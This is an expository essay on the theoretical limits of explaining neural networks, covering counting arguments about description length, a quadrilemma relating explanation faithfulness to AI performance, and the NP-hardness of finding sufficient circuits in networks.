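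Twenty binary inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. Suppose we allow a description of 10,000 characters, about four pages, at 8 bits per character.

| Yes/no functions of 20 binary inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2^1,048,576 |
| Those that some text of at most 10,000 characters describes exactly | Fewer than 2^80,001 |
| Those that some such text describes with at most 10 per cent of answers wrong | Fewer than about 2^571,800 |

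For the last row, fewer than 2^491,800 functions disagree with a given function on at most a tenth of the inputs. Multiplying this by the number of texts gives an upper limit on how many functions the texts can cover. Allowing for error lets the texts cover far more functions, but still fewer than one in 2^476,000.

Rao uses a similar counting argument to prove that almost every such function disagrees with every sufficiently short description on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for descriptions of up to nearly 1,048,576 bits, but the calculation in the proof supports it only up to about 189,000 bits. That is still more than twice the 80,000 bits in our four pages.

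These counts are about functions picked at random, and trained networks compute very different functions. A random function is a list of a million coin tosses, and seeing half of the list would not help anyone predict the rest. If a network does well on inputs it was not trained on, its function must have some regularity that training could use.

A small network can't compute most of these functions. If it has 2,000 weights of 32 bits each, they take up 64,000 bits, so a text of 10,000 characters can hold all the weights and a short program to run them. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out a short description of a small network, though the description may explain nothing, as with the Alignment Research Center's 432 weights.

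### Short programs that explain nothing

The instruction "run this code on this data with this random seed" is another short description that explains nothing. For Nanda and colleagues' network, the code would take a few pages at most, and one line could generate all the training examples. If the computer repeats the arithmetic exactly, the instruction determines every weight and logit, including the small deviations that the five-cosine formula misses. This makes it more accurate than the formula, and it is still shorter than the list of weights. But a reader would not learn from it that the network adds by rotation. The researchers could already train such networks, and they still had to analyze a trained one to discover this.

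The same instruction would be long for a large language model, because it would have to include the training text. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about arbitrary facts implies that any other program that reproduced all the model's answers would also have to contain the facts the model had learned. A complete account of a large language model would therefore probably be too long to read, though nobody has proved this for a particular model.

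### Accounts that the theorem doesn't cover

An explanation in Rao's sense gives an output for every prompt. "Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin" gives no output for a prompt about chess, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. We could turn it into a function by adding a rule for every other prompt. If the result were still much simpler than Haiku, the theorem would show that its output differed from Haiku's on some prompt, but the errors might all come from the rules we had added.

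The theorem doesn't rule out statements with a margin of error either. Suppose a formula's result is always within one percentage point of the pneumonia network's estimate. In Rao's terms the formula has an error, since it rarely gives the network's exact number, but the statement that it is always within one point is exactly true. Whether a short enough formula exists depends on the network.

Rao's definition is also too generous in one respect, because it compares only outputs. Under this definition, "It adds modulo 59" is a perfect explanation of both the clock and the pizza networks, although it leaves out how either of them adds.

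Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations, and negligible error all at once, and suggests that some current proposals implicitly require all three. This may be true of proposals that require a simple imitation of an entire model, but a law that gives rejected applicants the right to a true reason for the decision requires much less.

### Smooth functions and single cases

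Counting yes/no functions is of little use for studying networks whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. Rao considers functions whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. We can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into a grid and listing one output for each cell. With ten divisions per variable, a function of two variables needs 100 cells and a function of 20 variables needs 10^20.

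Rao infers that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the grid shows only that a description of this length is enough, and Rao's formula for the minimum length grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Some gradual functions do need enormous descriptions, but others, such as the average of 20 numbers, don't.

Explanations of single cases can be much shorter. Suppose a lender's network estimates the risk of default from inputs that all run from 0 to 1, and its estimates for two applicants never differ by more than half the distance between their inputs. If the estimate for one applicant is 31 per cent, it must be between 30 and 32 per cent for everyone within a distance of 0.02. The single figure of 31 per cent therefore describes the network's output in this neighbourhood to within one percentage point, however many inputs the network has.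 This description is true, but it doesn't explain why the applicant received that estimate.

Rao argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood. The proof works when one number fits the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides them into regions, each with its own number, but does not count the bits needed to store those numbers or a rule for calculating them. Even so, a local explanation never has to be longer than a global one of the same accuracy, since the global one also works locally.

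### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the AI performs. They prove what they call a quadrilemma, meaning that these four conditions can't all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where it takes a long program to produce the right answers even from the questions.
- The AI performs well.
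- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as we like.

Suzuki and Wang don't try to define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, and show that a completely faithful one can't be. Their inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

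Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI assigns to the right answer y, given the question x, and L|e| is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, and c is the same constant for every AI, question and answer. Logarithms are to base 2.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probability for each answer and use it to give short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. An answer with a probability of 1/8 gets a code of about 3 bits. A program made up of the explanation and the code can recover the answer, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that can. The extra logarithm comes from the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

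For example, suppose the shortest program for an answer has 1,000 bits, and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2^−100. The code then takes 100 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs about 880 bits, or 126 characters at 7 bits each.

This limit is easy to meet. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of the answer, and the inequality never requires an explanation for a single question to be much longer than the answer. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole AI by pointing out that these must be at least as long as the explanation for any single question, apart from a constant. But this shows only that an explanation of the whole AI must be at least about as long as one of its longer answers.

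The same proof gives a stronger result if we treat a long list of questions as a single question. Suppose there are 1,000 factual questions, and each answer takes 50 bits that can't be worked out from the questions or the other answers. The full list then takes 50,000 bits. If the AI gives each right answer a probability of one half, the codes take 1,000 bits, so the explanation must supply about 49,000. With enough facts, a complete explanation becomes too long for anyone to read.

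Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits of English a year. The weights of a small language model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, total 28 billion bits, or seven years of reading. A hundred people reading eight hours a day would finish them in about eleven weeks and still have no idea how the model works, so length is not the main problem with reading the weights. A long account with readable entries would be more useful, even if no single person could read all of it, just as people use encyclopaedias they will never finish.

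One objection is that long texts can be easy to understand if they are regular, like "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang reply that a short program could produce such a text, and their theorem would rule out that program too. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex a practical environment is. They think producing good text probably requires a long program, because no program did it before large language models. If someone discovered a short program that wrote as well as these models, the quadrilemma would no longer be an obstacle.

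They also found that the complexity of the whole relation between inputs and outputs is the wrong thing to measure. They construct a relation by moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that takes a very long program to write out. The shortest program for this relation can be made arbitrarily long, yet a much shorter program predicts it almost perfectly. Here again, a simple function must differ from a complicated one, but the difference hardly matters.

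The argument also covers a network's internals if we count its activations as part of the output. A completely faithful explanation would then have to reproduce every activation. Suzuki and Wang expect AI explanations to remain "unfaithful" and recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application. Their proof supports this recommendation, but an explanation limited to those parts need not be false, even though it is incomplete.

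### The cost of finding a circuit

A separate question is how hard it is to find a short account when one exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this question for multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons without attention. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it still produces the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. The entire network is always a sufficient circuit, so the difficulty is finding a small one.

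A network with 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible sets of neurons. A computer testing a billion sets per second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit is NP-complete even for a single input. We can check a proposed circuit quickly, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays practical for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. When the circuit has to work for every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe to be harder still.

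| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A few neurons of which every sufficient circuit contains at least one | At least as hard as NP-complete problems | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
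| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Quick | Not known |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it can't do without | Quick | Not known |

The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so researchers can't easily tell whether there are many that a search could find by chance.

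The search in the fourth row is quick because it looks only for a correlation, like Jonas and Kording's search for transistors that responded to brightness.

The search in the last row is quick for a different reason. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time until none are left. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point removing one neuron must make it wrong. The neurons present just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron removed next. It may contain many others it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what existing automatic methods find, including one by Conmy and others that removes a component whenever doing so has little effect. This would explain why such methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

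*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, criticises the belief that networks must be easy to reverse-engineer because we can observe and change every part of them. The criticism is fair, since access to 100 neurons doesn't reduce the number of sets of neurons to test.

But these results are about the worst case. Sudoku is NP-complete if the grid can be any size, yet people still solve the puzzles in newspapers. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate some of the circuit problems for single inputs into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Their proofs also mostly require the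 circuit to reproduce the output exactly, and the team leaves approximate circuits for later work.

Researchers also don't have to test every set of neurons to find a circuit. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method by noticing patterns in one network's weights and activations. The proofs make it unlikely that one fast procedure will find the smallest circuit in every network, but researchers may still find circuits in many of the networks they care about.

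### Checking an account

We can check that a circuit is sufficient for one input by removing the other neurons and running the network once. A computer could quickly repeat this check for all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary inputs, but not for every prompt to a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. This is partly why circuits that are sufficient for every possible input are so hard to find. Even if someone proposed the right one, there would probably be no quick way to confirm it in the worst case.

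A proof can sometimes replace the separate checks, as it did for part of Yip and colleagues' account of modular addition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about searching for circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Some accounts can therefore be verified, but nobody has verified a complete account of a large language model.

Narrower claims are easier to check. Lindsey and colleagues could test the Texas step without knowing how Haiku handles every other prompt. But interventions prove little if researchers may choose any alignment map.

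Verifying that a network has no short account is also hard. Producing a short program for a function is enough to show that its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, is low. But no general method can calculate that length, so when researchers fail to find a short program, we usually can't tell whether none exists or they missed it.
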